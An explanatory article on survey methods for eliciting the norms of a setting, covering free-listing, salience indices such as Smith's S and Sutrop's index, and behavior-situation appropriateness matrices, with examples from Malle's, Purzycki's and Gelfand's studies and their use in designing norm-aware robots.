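# Survey and Free-Listing Methods for Eliciting the Norms of a Setting

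## What a setting's norms are, and what a survey of them must produce

Social norms are the informal rules that members of a community expect one another to follow. Many of them belong to a setting, a recognizable kind of place or occasion with its own expectations, such as a library, a clinic waiting room, or a funeral. Communities write down few of these rules, and people who follow them every day seldom need to state them, so researchers who want a record of a setting's norms question the people who know it. Anthropologists and psychologists developed the methods, and engineers have adopted them to help robots and software assistants behave acceptably in the same settings. What a survey must produce depends on what counts as a norm and who will use the answers.

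### A working definition

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, has refined one definition of a norm over several papers with various collaborators. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) define a norm as an instruction, within a given community, to perform or not perform an action in a specific context, provided that enough members follow the instruction and demand that of each other. The definition has five parts (community, context, action, demand and compliance) and does not specify how many members are enough.

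The definition includes the community because one group may require an act that another doesn't care about. Guests take off their shoes in a Japanese home, but in many other places nobody minds either way. The choice of respondents therefore partly determines which norms a survey finds.

The action in a norm can be a bodily act, a mental act, an omission or the bringing about of a result (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*). A norm differs from a value because it is tied to an action in a context. Fairness is a value, which people can honor in many ways across most of life, while "get in line to order" is a norm because it specifies one action at a coffee counter.

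Context is the least precisely defined of the five. In the 2019 paper, it includes the room, the time of day, the kind of event, the people present and their roles, and the agent's own role. Nobody has a test for when two contexts are the same, and Malle and colleagues concede that the question is one of the hardest in cognitive science. Even a formal and an informal restaurant have different norms. So the survey designer uses judgment to decide whether "library" is one setting or whether the reading room and the children's corner need separate questions.

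A norm is more than a habit because people demand that others follow it. Many coffee drinkers take milk, but none of them insists that the others do, so Malle and colleagues class the practice as a widespread preference. Queuing for the coffee is a norm because people expect everyone there to do it. Malle and colleagues leave punishment out of the definition because a community might uphold a norm without ever having to sanction anyone.

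What people commonly do can differ from what they approve of. A community may keep demanding a behavior long after most of its members have given it up. Some researchers build this distinction into their software. For example, *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a system with separate extraction rules for statements of frequency ("People commonly do X") and statements of what people should do.

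Surveys have particular trouble measuring compliance. Malle and colleagues report "prevalence rates" for the norms people stated when they saw an everyday scene, from 94% for the most prevalent norm down to 21% for the eighth. These rates measure how many respondents thought of a norm, not how many people obey it. A norm that everyone follows but few think to mention would have a low rate.

### Prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions

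Norms come in three kinds. A prescription is something people are supposed to do, a prohibition is something they must not do, and a permission is something they may do. In a library, keeping quiet is prescribed, shouting is prohibited, and reading the newspaper is permitted.

Permissions fit the definition awkwardly, because nobody demands that a visitor read the newspaper. A permission records that the community makes no demand against an act, which is useful mainly because a newcomer cannot otherwise tell an acceptable act from one that no one has considered. The word "may" is also ambiguous. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, every act that is not forbidden is permissible, including obligatory acts. In ordinary speech, "you may sit here" usually means that sitting is optional, and *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* adopts that reading for "can" and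 "may" within imperatives. Respondents do not keep to one reading. When *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) asked people what one is allowed to do in a pictured library, 32% included being quiet, which most visitors would call a duty.

The kinds of norm also guide action differently. In the scheme that Malle and colleagues propose for artificial agents, a prescription generates a goal, a permission lets the agent keep a goal it already has, and a prohibition stops it from pursuing one. A single prescription can be enough to settle what to do next, but a person who knows any number of prohibitions may still not know how to behave. A survey also can't list everything that is forbidden in a setting, because the prohibitions are endless. It can at most collect those that someone there might plausibly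 break. For example, a beach may need a rule about nudity, because some beaches allow it, but it doesn't need one about murder.

### Why a norm belongs to a role as well as a place

What a person is supposed to do in a restaurant depends on their role. The waiter is supposed to take orders, carry plates and bring the bill, and the customer is supposed to order, eat and pay. A customer who walked into the kitchen to fetch a plate would break a norm, as would a waiter who sat down at a table and began to eat, although each act is ordinary for the other person. The question "What are you supposed to do in a restaurant?" therefore has no single answer until the respondent knows who "you" are, so Malle and colleagues opened each trial of their listing study with a sentence that gave the respondent a role in the scene.

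Leaving out the role also causes errors later. A machine that learned classroom norms by watching, with no notion of roles, would see thirty people sitting quietly and one walking around and talking, and would infer that the teacher was violating the norms. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) therefore specify the community in which the robot will work and its role there before they identify any norms.

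### The parts of a deontic statement

A norm survey should produce a set of deontic statements, each recording who is obliged, forbidden or permitted to do what, and when. Political scientists who study institutions have long broken rules into such parts with a scheme called the Institutional Grammar. *IG Parser* (Frantz, 2025), a paper on software for the scheme, gives the example of a rule about an officer who learns of a violation. The officer is the actor (the grammar's term is "attributes"), "must" is the deontic, fining and reporting are the aim, the violator is the object, and learning of the violation is the activation condition. An "or else" component can hold the penalty for non-compliance. Under the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), coders read a rule that names no condition as applying "under all conditions".

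That default is risky for everyday norms, because almost all of them have exceptions. Engineers who write rules for assistive robots put the exceptions in a separate clause of what they call SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the basic form as "when" a trigger occurs "then" respond, "unless" some condition holds, "in which case" do something else. In a sample rule from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), a home-care robot tells its user about a meal within ten minutes of mealtime, unless the user is busy, in which case it reminds them later.

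Exceptions can have exceptions. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. It then declines and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The paper replaces "unless" with an if–then–else chain because the English word is ambiguous. If "unless" is read as an inclusive "or", the rule "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" is satisfied whenever the user is undressed, whatever the robot does with the curtains, so a usable entry has to state what happens in the exceptional case.

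The remaining part is strength. Talking on the phone in a train and shoving a passenger to the ground are both prohibited, but people don't consider them equally bad. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle tested whether English speakers agree on how to order the words for these degrees of strength. Respondents in four online studies ranked or rated terms such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden". In the last study, 190 people did both, each for either eight prescription terms or eight prohibition terms. Malle kept the terms whose confidence intervals did not overlap under either method, which left five terms of each kind. On a scale from 1 to 11, the prohibitions run from "frowned upon" (4.25) through "objectionable" (5.89), "unacceptable" (7.31) and "barred" (9.47) to "forbidden" (10.58). The prescriptions run from "suggested" (5.36) through "encouraged", "called for" and "expected"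 to "required" (10.30). Agreement was high, but respondents judged the words without reference to particular acts, and Malle leaves open whether "unacceptable" expresses the same strength for a rude remark as for an injury.

A norm's strength matters most when norms conflict. Malle and colleagues place every norm on a scale from −1 (the strongest prohibition) through 0 (permission) to +1 (the strongest prescription), and have the robot choose the action that reaches its goal with the least serious violation of norms. A robot that could only sort actions into "must" and "must not" could not work out that lying is the lesser wrong when a lie would save a life.

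A survey should record the strength of a norm separately from the certainty that it exists. Sarathy and colleagues give each norm an interval between 0 and 1. The interval's position shows how far the evidence supports the norm, and its width shows how thin that evidence is. In their invented library, "yelling is forbidden" has the interval 0.9 to 1, and "talking is forbidden" has 0.3 to 0.6 because the evidence points both ways. A rule can be weak but certain, as when everyone agrees that people frown on loud typing. It can also be strong but doubtful, as when half the respondents think food is strictly forbidden and the other half have never heard of the rule. Averaging the answers into one number would hide the disagreement and make these two rules look alike.

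### One entry for a library

Sarathy and colleagues open with an example that involves nearly all of these parts. A phone rings in a library. Its owner whispers "hold on", walks outside, and takes the call in a normal voice. At least three norms apply: people answer when called, they must not talk on the phone in a library, and they may whisper there briefly. As a deontic statement, the prohibition might look like this.

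| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Visitor |
| Operator | Forbidden |
| Action | Talking on the phone |
| Conditions | Inside the library, during opening hours |
| Exceptions | The visitor may whisper a few words to the caller while walking out |
| Strength | "Unacceptable", the middle of the five grades of prohibition |

The strength and the opening hours are placeholders here, for respondents to fill in. The role line keeps the rule from applying to the librarian, who answers the desk telephone all day. The division between conditions and exceptions is partly a choice about how to record the norm. One could delete the exception and write a separate norm for "a visitor on the way out with a ringing phone", and Malle and colleagues do something similar for a nurse-assistant robot. The robot is to be quiet in a patient's room, to answer when the patient asks a question there, and to announce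 itself when it brings medication. These rules contradict one another only if "patient's room" counts as a single context.

A set of such entries also needs a convention for everything it leaves out, and designers disagree about which one to use. Malle and colleagues treat an action with no entry as irrelevant to the context. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that learns from demonstrations and assumes any action it has not observed is forbidden until it has evidence to the contrary. The choice matters for a survey because respondents always leave things out. If missing actions are treated as forbidden, a forgotten permission would stop a library robot from doing something harmless, whereas if they are treated as irrelevant, the harmful omission is a forgotten prohibition.

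### Why designers want norm sets, and three ways to ask for them

Designers of robots and assistants want explicit norm sets partly because it is hard to learn prohibitions by watching people, since there is usually nothing to see when everyone complies. An agent with written norms can also cite them to justify its actions, and Scheutz and Little argue that an agent which has only learned a reward signal cannot do this. Malle and colleagues expect the first survey to produce only a Starting Norm Base. For a nurse assistant, they would supplement it from training materials, hospital manuals and interviews, and then have people correct it by reacting to the robot's proposals.

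Researchers use three main forms of survey to fill in the entries. In free-listing, respondents see the setting, such as a picture of a library, and write down whatever rules come to mind when asked, "What are you not allowed to do here?" In a rating survey, the researcher specifies the behavior and the situation and asks for a number: "How appropriate is it to talk on the phone in a library, from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate)?" In a factorial vignette survey, respondents judge a short scenario whose details the researcher varies: "A student's phone rings in a crowded reading room. She whispers 'hold on' and leaves before she takes the call. Was that acceptable?" Another respondent might read that the room was empty, that she stayed in her seat, or that the call came from a hospital. Only free-listing can reveal an action the researcher had not thought of, but someone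 has to code the answers because they are in respondents' own words. Ratings give more information about a norm's strength. Vignettes give the most direct evidence about its conditions and exceptions, but only those the researcher chose to vary.

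## Free-listing, in which respondents name the norms themselves

Anthropologists have used free-listing since the 1960s to find out what people know about a category and how much of that knowledge they share. They have collected lists of animals, color words in English and Estonian, plants that treat intestinal worms, and things that gods like and dislike. A survey of library norms uses the same technique with a category such as "things you are not allowed to do here".

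### The argument for an open question

Researchers who write a questionnaire must decide beforehand which norms to ask about, so the answers are limited to the researchers' own categories. Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues make this objection to standard morality questionnaires in *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for example, asks how relevant love of country or God's approval is to a person's sense of right and wrong. They argue that people in many places can make no sense of such items and that many languages have no word for "moral".

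People who do not read or count also find rating scales tiring and unnatural. Purzycki and colleagues cite the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who tried a ready-made measure of morality in Montenegro, got answers that missed the point of the questions, and had to use open questions instead.

Free-listing asks much less of respondents, who only have to talk. They don't have to give opinions on matters they have never considered, which Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017) count among the method's main benefits in *AnthroTools*, a paper on software for analyzing free-lists. The answers can also surprise the researcher. Someone designing a library survey would probably include food and noise but might not think to ask about visitors putting books back on the shelves, which some librarians would rather they didn't do.

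The researcher still influences the answers by choosing the category and wording the question. Purzycki and colleagues worked in eight places and could not use the same question in all of them. They asked the Indo-Fijians of Lovu what makes "a good, virtuous, moral person", the Hadza of Tanzania what makes someone "with good character or behavior", and villagers on the coast of Tanna, in Vanuatu, what makes someone good or not good. Each wording made sense locally, but the eight sets of answers are replies to slightly different questions.

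### Choosing a category

Free-listing works best on a category with clear boundaries. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, reanalyzed 28 sets of lists that various researchers had collected. In one set, 33 people named an average of 22 fruits each but only 62 different fruits between them, and 97% of them named apples. In another, 36 people listing the characteristics of a good team leader averaged fewer than seven each but gave 151 different answers, and a third of them gave the most common one, "good listener". The norms of a single, familiar setting are probably less clearly bounded than fruits but more clearly bounded than the characteristics of a good leader.

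In *Considerations for Collecting Freelists in the Field*, Quinlan (2005) drew on her work on medicinal plants in the Caribbean and reported that people asked about a broad topic leave items out and answer in clusters, one mental subcategory at a time. Her remedy is successive free-listing, in which the answers to one list narrow the topic of the next. A researcher studying hospital norms could first ask people to list the places and occasions in a hospital where they would behave differently, and then ask for the norms of each one, such as the waiting room, the ward at night or the canteen.

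### Collecting the lists

The probe should make clear that the researcher wants everything the respondent can think of. Studies collected by Weller and colleagues use phrases such as "There's no limit, so take your time." In a norm survey, the researcher also has to specify which kind of norm to list and which role the respondent should imagine.

Time limits in the collected studies included ten minutes for listing birds, five for the qualities of a leader and three for brands of soda. A minute may be enough for norms, since most people in Malle and colleagues' 2021 listing study stopped before their 60 seconds per scene ran out.

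When a respondent stops, the interviewer can ask what others there are (a nonspecific prompt), repeat the respondent's earlier answers and ask for more like them (a semantic prompt), or go through the alphabet one letter at a time (an alphabetic prompt). The alphabetic prompt can help people recall names of drugs or birds, but it probably won't help them recall rules, which have no fixed names. The semantic prompt is therefore the natural choice for norms.

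How respondents give their lists also matters. Quinlan recommends written lists wherever people are literate, and advises interviewers collecting spoken lists to keep bystanders from contributing. In one study that Weller and colleagues include, people listed the things that mothers do, either online, on paper or face to face. Cooking was the most common answer in all three groups, but 74% of people gave it in the paper and face-to-face groups, compared with 56% online. The instructions differed slightly between groups, so the medium may not explain the whole gap.

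The rarer the norms a researcher wants to catch, the more respondents the study needs. If one person in five would mention a certain rule, the chance that none of 14 respondents mentions it is 0.8^14, or about 4%, so the rule is very likely to come up at least once in 14 interviews. This assumes that respondents mention the rule independently of one another, which is only roughly true.

Collecting every rule is much harder. Weller and colleagues estimated how many people they would have to interview before each new person added less than one new item. Across the 28 sets, the median was 75 and the range was 15 to 194. They also estimated the full size of each category with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one person names 15 illnesses, another names 31, and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 15 × 31 / 5 = 93. For fruits, this method gave 73 and their other model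 gave 53, which is a tolerable difference. For the qualities of a leader, the estimates were 1,165 and 261, which suggests that the category has no definite size.

Weller and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim to collect the most salient items, and that getting more answers from each person is an efficient way to do so. Ten people who listed everything they could think of supplied 95% of the most salient items, compared with 53% when each person gave only three answers. *Free List Interviewing* (2023), a chapter in a handbook on teaching research methods, likewise recommends probing questions because they draw more information from small samples. Weller and colleagues were also surprised to find that new items stopped appearing sooner when each person contributed less. Researchers who stop interviewing when they hear nothing new may therefore be stopping only because their respondents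 gave short lists.

Before scoring the lists, researchers have to correct the order numbers, decide what to do with respondents who answered "I don't know", and merge paraphrases such as "be silent" and "don't talk" under one label.

### Smith's S and Sutrop's index

A count of how many people listed an item ignores the order in which they listed it. People tend to give the most widely shared items first, a pattern that Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane trace to work by Romney and D'Andrade in 1964. Smith's S, which the anthropologist J. J. Smith described in 1993, combines how often an item is listed with how early it appears in each list.

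S is the mean of an item's scores over all respondents. If a person lists n items, the item in position k scores (n + 1 − k)/n, so the first item scores 1 and the last scores 1/n, with equal steps between them. An item that the person did not list scores 0, and these zeros count toward the mean.

Suppose three people list the norms of a library:

- A: be quiet, return books, no food
- B: no food, be quiet
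- C: return books, be quiet, no phone calls, no running

Respondent A lists "be quiet" first of three norms (3/3), B lists it second of two (1/2), and C lists it second of four (3/4). The mean of these scores is 0.75. The table gives all five norms and a second index.

| Norm | A | B | C | Smith's S | Sutrop's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be quiet | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Return books | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
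| No food | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| No phone calls | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| No running | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The second index comes from Urmas Sutrop, who studied Estonian color terms. It is F/(N × mP), where F is the number of respondents who listed the item, N is the total number of respondents, and mP is the item's mean position on the lists that include it. All three respondents listed "be quiet", in positions 1, 2 and 2, so its mean position is 1.67 and its index is 3/(3 × 1.67) = 0.60.

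The two indices rank the norms in the same order here, but only Smith's S depends on list length. If everyone names an item second, Sutrop's index is always 0.5, whereas S is 0.5 if the lists have two items and 0.95 if they have twenty. Either approach is defensible. Coming second out of twenty does seem to mean more than coming second out of two, but a person's twentieth answer is weak evidence of how readily the second came to mind.

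Oddly, a rule's score on Sutrop's index can also fall when one more person names it, if that person names it late. "No food" scores 0.33 because A put it third and B put it first. It would still score 0.33 if A had never mentioned food, and only 0.27 if A had added another rule before it and mentioned food fourth. With Smith's S, one more mention always raises the score.

Other researchers have tried to improve or replace these measures. Robbins, Nolan and Chen (2017), in *An Improved Measure of Cognitive Salience in Free Listing Tasks*, proposed an index that runs from 0 to 1 regardless of the length of the lists or the number of respondents, and tried it on foods listed by Marshallese migrants. *Two Indices Are Better than One* (2021) recommends plotting frequency against mean position, because the two are only loosely correlated. In a norm survey, the plot can distinguish a rule that a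 few people name first, which may belong to a subgroup such as parents with small children, from a rule that many people name late, which is probably something everyone knows but nobody finds urgent. A combined score could be the same for both.

Most studies also report S without a margin of error. Major-Smith and Purzycki (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, recommend resampling. This means drawing respondents at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculating S, many times over, to see how much the score varies. One possible draw from the three library lists is A, B and B again, in which "no food" (0.78) moves ahead of "be quiet" (0.67). Three lists are far too few, but the same problem can affect a ranking of norms whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

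The scores also depend on how the researcher cleaned the data. Suppose someone writes "be quiet", "no food" and "no loud talking", and the coder counts the first and third as the same norm. Its two scores are 1 and 0.33. Adding them gives 1.33, which is above the maximum of 1, averaging them gives 0.67, and keeping the earlier one gives 1. Purzycki and colleagues keep the earlier one. Dropping items that only one person mentioned also changes the scores. Purzycki and colleagues kept such items, and they give this as one reason their scores may be too low. By the formula, this is true only for items that come later in the list. Removing an item raises the scores of those after it but lowers the scores of those before it, except the first.

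### Good and bad people in eight places

Purzycki and colleagues used the method on an unusually varied sample that included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, two groups on the island of Tanna, both Christian villagers and Hindu Indo-Fijians in Fiji, Hindu villagers in Mauritius, a fishing village on the Brazilian island of Marajó, and Buddhists in Kyzyl, the capital of the Tyva Republic in Siberia. Each person listed up to five behaviors that make someone good and up to five that make someone bad. In total, 643 people responded for the good list and 650 for the bad list.

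Over the whole sample, the most salient answer to the first question was that a good person has a good heart or behaves well (S = 0.22), which only restates the question. Next came being generous or sharing (0.18), helpful (0.17), honest (0.14), respectful (0.13), loving (0.11) and kind (0.10). For a bad person, theft was most salient (0.26), followed by dishonesty (0.16), violence (0.15), and drugs and alcohol (0.12).

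These scores look low because an item scores well only if many people list it and list it early. S equals the share of people who listed an item multiplied by its average score among them. Even theft appeared on only 235 people's lists (36%), with an average score of 0.71, so its S is 0.36 × 0.71 = 0.26. Order of mention can also reverse a ranking by frequency. More people listed "respectful" than "honest" (144 against 129), but they listed it later, so its S is lower.

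Places differ more than the pooled figures show. The table shows the highest-scoring answer in each place, excluding answers that only restated the question.

| Place | A good person | A bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | Is generous, shares (0.40) | Steals (0.46) |
| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | Is hospitable (0.45) | Steals (0.37) |
| Yasawa, Fiji | Goes to church (0.39) | Steals (0.33) |
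| Lovu, Fiji | Is honest (0.38) | Steals (0.36) |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Is loving (0.40) | Murders (0.34) |
| Mauritius | Speaks well (0.33) | Is violent (0.30) |
| Tyva Republic, Russia | Is honest (0.28) | Is dishonest (0.35) |
| Marajó, Brazil | Is helpful (0.18) | Is ignorant or arrogant (0.14) |

Going to church and speaking politely don't fit easily into the theories behind the standard questionnaires, which is the best evidence Purzycki and colleagues have for their argument. The Brazilian answer depends on the local word *ignorante*, which on Marajó describes someone who disregards other people's opinions and thinks their own superior. A translated questionnaire that asked about "ignorance" would have missed this meaning. The low scores on Marajó also show that people there gave scattered answers, with no single item standing out.

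Respondents had just played a game designed to measure honesty, which may have prompted them to list honesty as a norm. Purzycki and colleagues reply that about fifteen minutes and other questions separated the game from the free-listing, and that in some places hardly anyone mentioned honesty. Among the players, 40 of 76 people in Lovu listed it, compared with one of 76 in inland Tanna. Their reply is fairly convincing, at least against the idea that the game had the same effect everywhere.

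The game also let them check whether the lists were related to behavior. Each player, alone and unobserved, had 30 coins and two cups, one for a distant stranger and one for themselves or for somebody local. For each coin, they picked a cup in their head, rolled a die, and put the coin in that cup or the other depending on the color that came up, so they could easily cheat without anyone knowing. Each mention of honesty or dishonesty in a player's lists was associated with about 3% higher odds of giving a coin to the stranger. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.96 to 1.12, so there may be no effect. The lists are at best weak evidence of how people will behave when nobody is watching.

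The study has a more basic limitation as a source of norms for a particular setting. The probe asked for behaviors, but most of the top answers are traits such as "honest" and "kind", which are closer to values than to norms. Purzycki and colleagues suggest asking next when, where and toward whom people think the prescriptions apply.

### Eight pictured scenes in sixty seconds

Malle and colleagues asked about particular settings. They began with 40 everyday places, kept only the public ones because these seemed most likely to have shared norms, and chose eight that were familiar and easy to photograph. These were a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. They recruited 121 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analyzed responses from 119 after removing duplicate accounts.

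Each person saw four of the scenes and answered the same question about all of them: "What are you supposed to do here?", "What are you allowed to do here?" or "What are you not allowed to do here?" They typed as many answers as they could in 60 seconds. They gave an average of 6.11 answers per scene, two thirds of them in the first 30 seconds.

To measure agreement, Malle and colleagues calculated the share of respondents who listed each of the ten most common norms of each kind for each scene. To measure how specific a norm is to its context, they checked whether it was also in the top ten for any of the other seven scenes.

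| Kind of norm | Norms listed per scene | Average agreement on the top ten | Top-ten norms unique to one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 6.37 | 37% | 87.5% |
| Permissions | 7.03 | 38% | 82.5% |
| Prohibitions | 4.95 | 27% | 48.8% |

People found it harder to say what is forbidden than what is required or allowed. They listed fewer prohibitions, agreed on them less, and listed many of the same ones for different places. The difference in number between prescriptions and prohibitions was about two thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.66). Malle and colleagues suspect that a scene directly brings to mind what to do in it, while people think of a prohibition only when they consider breaking it.

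The three differences might have arisen because "not allowed" is a negative phrase and takes longer to process. So the researchers ran the study again with the word "forbidden", 120 people per kind of norm and 30 seconds per scene, and found the same differences. They also asked some people what came to mind when they saw the scene. For the restaurant, only one of the top ten prescriptions matched any of the top ten associations. This means that people who list norms are doing something other than describing the picture.

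Permissions often differed from prescriptions, although the two show similar patterns in the table. Of the 80 most common prescriptions, 37.5% did not appear among the common permissions for the same scene, and of the 40 that ranked in the top five, half did not. In the logical sense, "allowed" includes duties, but many respondents evidently skipped their duties and listed what they were free to do. A survey that asks only one of the three questions will therefore miss norms that another would have brought up.

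The 119 respondents were spread over three questions and two sets of scenes, so only about 20 people answered any given question about a given scene, and 37% agreement means seven or eight of them. The larger replication makes the differences between kinds of norm fairly secure, but establishing the list of norms for a particular scene, such as a boardroom, would require more respondents.

The figures for context specificity probably make free-listing look more discriminating than it is. People list different norms for a cave and a boardroom because the two have little in common, and the lists for eight kinds of restaurant would very likely overlap far more. A norm can also apply in a scene even if too few people list it to put it in the top ten. When Malle and colleagues later showed participants norms from other scenes, the participants accepted about half of them.

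### Biases that come with the form

Clustering affects the scores as well as the completeness of a list. Someone who starts with the noise rules of a library may give four of them in a row ("no talking", "no phone calls", "no music", "whisper") before mentioning food or borrowing. Food then scores low because the person happened to start with noise. Averaging over many respondents reduces this effect, but not if most of them start with the same topic.

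Respondents who list many items have more influence on S than others. For example, the tenth item on a list of twenty scores 0.55, while the second item on a list of two scores 0.5. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane warn that people with long lists can dominate the salience scores, and their software can rescale the scores to correct for this. Malle and colleagues found that people differed greatly in how much they wrote, and that those who kept each entry short listed more norms. Some of the difference in list length probably reflects typing speed rather than knowledge of norms.

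The order in which people list norms reflects memory as well as importance. In Malle and colleagues' data, people tended to list more widely shared norms earlier, but the correlation was modest (r = −0.26), so most of the variation in order has other causes. Norms also come to mind because people talk about them often or encountered them recently.

The lists from the eight field sites show that S is a misleading measure of seriousness. Murder reached an S of 0.10 only among the Hadza, while swearing reached it at three sites, all in Vanuatu and Fiji. People at those three sites probably don't consider swearing worse than murder. They presumably have to deal with swearing more often, and some may have been thinking of killing when they said "violence". A robot that took S as the strength of a norm would wrongly give the norm against swearing priority over the norm against murder at those sites.

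Finally, a cap on list length lowers S. A person's fifth item scores 0.2 if the list stops at five, but would score 0.73 if the same person went on to fifteen. Purzycki and colleagues acknowledge that their limit of five items lowered their scores.

An earlier study in Tyva, in which Purzycki encouraged people to list 10 to 15 things, gives some idea of the size of the effect. For a bad person, "untrustworthy" had an S of 0.66, alcohol abuse 0.53 and laziness 0.34, while in the capped study dishonesty had 0.35, drugs and alcohol 0.16 and laziness 0.13. The comparison isn't clean, since the earlier question was about good and bad Tyvans in particular, the sample was not restricted to Buddhists, and the coding differed. "Honest", however, scored lower in the earlier study, at 0.22 against 0.28 in the capped one. Still, it would be unwise to compare S between surveys that set different limits.

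Because of these biases, free-lists are often more useful as the first step of a survey than as the whole survey. Purzycki and colleagues suggest using the lists they collected to design rating scales, which would keep the items locally relevant and let every respondent judge all of them, including those that only a few people mentioned. *Ethnographic free-list data* (Purzycki, 2026) is a book-length guide to managing and analyzing free-lists.

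## Rating how appropriate each behavior is in each situation

Omissions from a free-list are hard to interpret. If nobody mentions singing among the things one must not do in a library, singing may be acceptable there, or it may be so clearly out of place that nobody thought of it. Researchers can resolve this with a rating survey. They choose a set of behaviors and a set of situations, and respondents rate how appropriate each behavior is in each situation. The average ratings fill a table called a behavior–situation matrix.

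### The case for fixed items

Ratings of fixed items are easier to compare than free-lists. Every cell holds answers to the same question, so a difference between two settings, countries or decades can't arise because people chose to talk about different things. For their free-lists, Purzycki and colleagues had to word their question differently from place to place, and a salience score changes with the limit on list length.

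Rating also demands less of memory than free-listing, because respondents judge items they are shown (recognition) instead of producing them unaided (recall). Someone who would never think to write "no singing" can still readily say that singing in a library is out of place.

Ratings measure disapproval more directly than salience does. People who had to rate both murder and swearing would almost certainly rate murder far lower, even at the sites where swearing was more salient. Ratings also need no coding, and an engineer can check a language model's predictions against the matrix cell by cell.

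### Price and Bouffard's two measures

The design comes from *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (Price and Bouffard, 1974). In that study, 52 undergraduates rated 15 behaviors in each of 15 situations, or 225 judgments per person, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The items came from diaries in which students had recorded what they did in a day. The behaviors included talking, eating, belching and fighting, and the situations included a church, a bus, a job interview and the student's own room.

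Behaviors, situations and particular combinations of the two each accounted for a substantial share of the variation in the ratings. Disagreement between raters accounted for much less of it, according to *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023), which repeated and extended the survey half a century later. The average rating of a behavior in a situation therefore describes a view that most of the students shared.

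Price and Bouffard named two of these sources of variation. Behavioral appropriateness is how acceptable a behavior is in general, measured by its average rating across all situations. Situational constraint is how much a situation restricts what people can acceptably do, measured by the average rating of all behaviors in it, with a low average meaning high constraint. Constraint was high in church, the job interview and the elevator, and low in the park, the dormitory lounge and the student's own room.

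In a second study, 42 other students rated the situations directly, for example on how far each one required people to "watch what they do" and how much potential for embarrassment it had. These students rated the situations with high constraint in the matrix as more embarrassing and more demanding of particular behavior.

### A small matrix, worked through

In this example with invented figures, respondents rate two behaviors in two settings on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate).

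| | Library | Park | Behavior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Reading a newspaper | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Situation mean | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.0 |

The behavior mean for laughing is (−1.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0, and for reading a newspaper it is (2.0 + 2.0)/2 = 2.0. A robot could use these means as defaults in a setting that the survey did not cover. It could offer someone a newspaper almost anywhere, but the 0 for laughing gives it no guidance. Respondents disapprove of laughing in one setting and approve of it in the other, so the robot has to know where it is.

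The situation mean is (−1.5 + 2.0)/2 = 0.25 for the library and (1.5 + 2.0)/2 = 1.75 for the park. The library has the lower mean, so it has the higher constraint. A designer can use this difference when a robot is about to do something that isn't in the table, because an unfamiliar act is more likely to give offense in the library.

A behavior's mean and a situation's mean don't determine the rating for a particular combination. If the two effects added up, laughing in the library would score the behavior's mean plus the library's mean minus the overall mean, or 0 + 0.25 − 1.0 = −0.75. The actual rating is −1.5, so laughing in the library is rated 0.75 points less appropriate than the two effects predict, and that difference is specific to the combination.

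The leftover part is easy to misread. It is also −0.75 for reading a newspaper in the park, even though people approve of reading there. Adding up the means predicts 2.75, which is above the top of the scale, and the actual rating is 2.0. A simpler calculation that subtracts only the behavior mean gives −1.5 and 1.5 for laughing and 0 in both places for the newspaper, so the designer can see that only the rule about laughing needs a condition about place.

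Researchers can also compare whole columns. If the same behaviors rate high and low in two situations, the two have similar norms. In *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, Price (1974) used this approach to group situations into four clusters and behaviors into four more, and found that some kinds of behavior were appropriate only in some kinds of situation. This comparison partly answers the question of when two contexts count as the same, but only for the behaviors in the rows. A library and a cinema might match on talking and singing but differ once someone adds a row for eating popcorn.

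### The same table in 33 nations

The psychologist Michele Gelfand used the design to compare "tight" nations, which have strong norms and little tolerance of deviance, with "loose" ones. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand 2011) surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. Respondents were asked "How appropriate is this behavior in this setting?" and rated 12 behaviors in 15 situations on a six-step scale.

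The team prepared its items more carefully than a one-country study needs to. Six people kept diaries for a day, four people with multicultural backgrounds added to the lists, and focus groups in the participating nations discussed 34 behaviors and 35 situations. They checked whether each item kept its meaning in translation, mattered locally, and could be interpreted in more than one way. The team also dropped running, which Price and Bouffard had included, because it is not possible on a bus.

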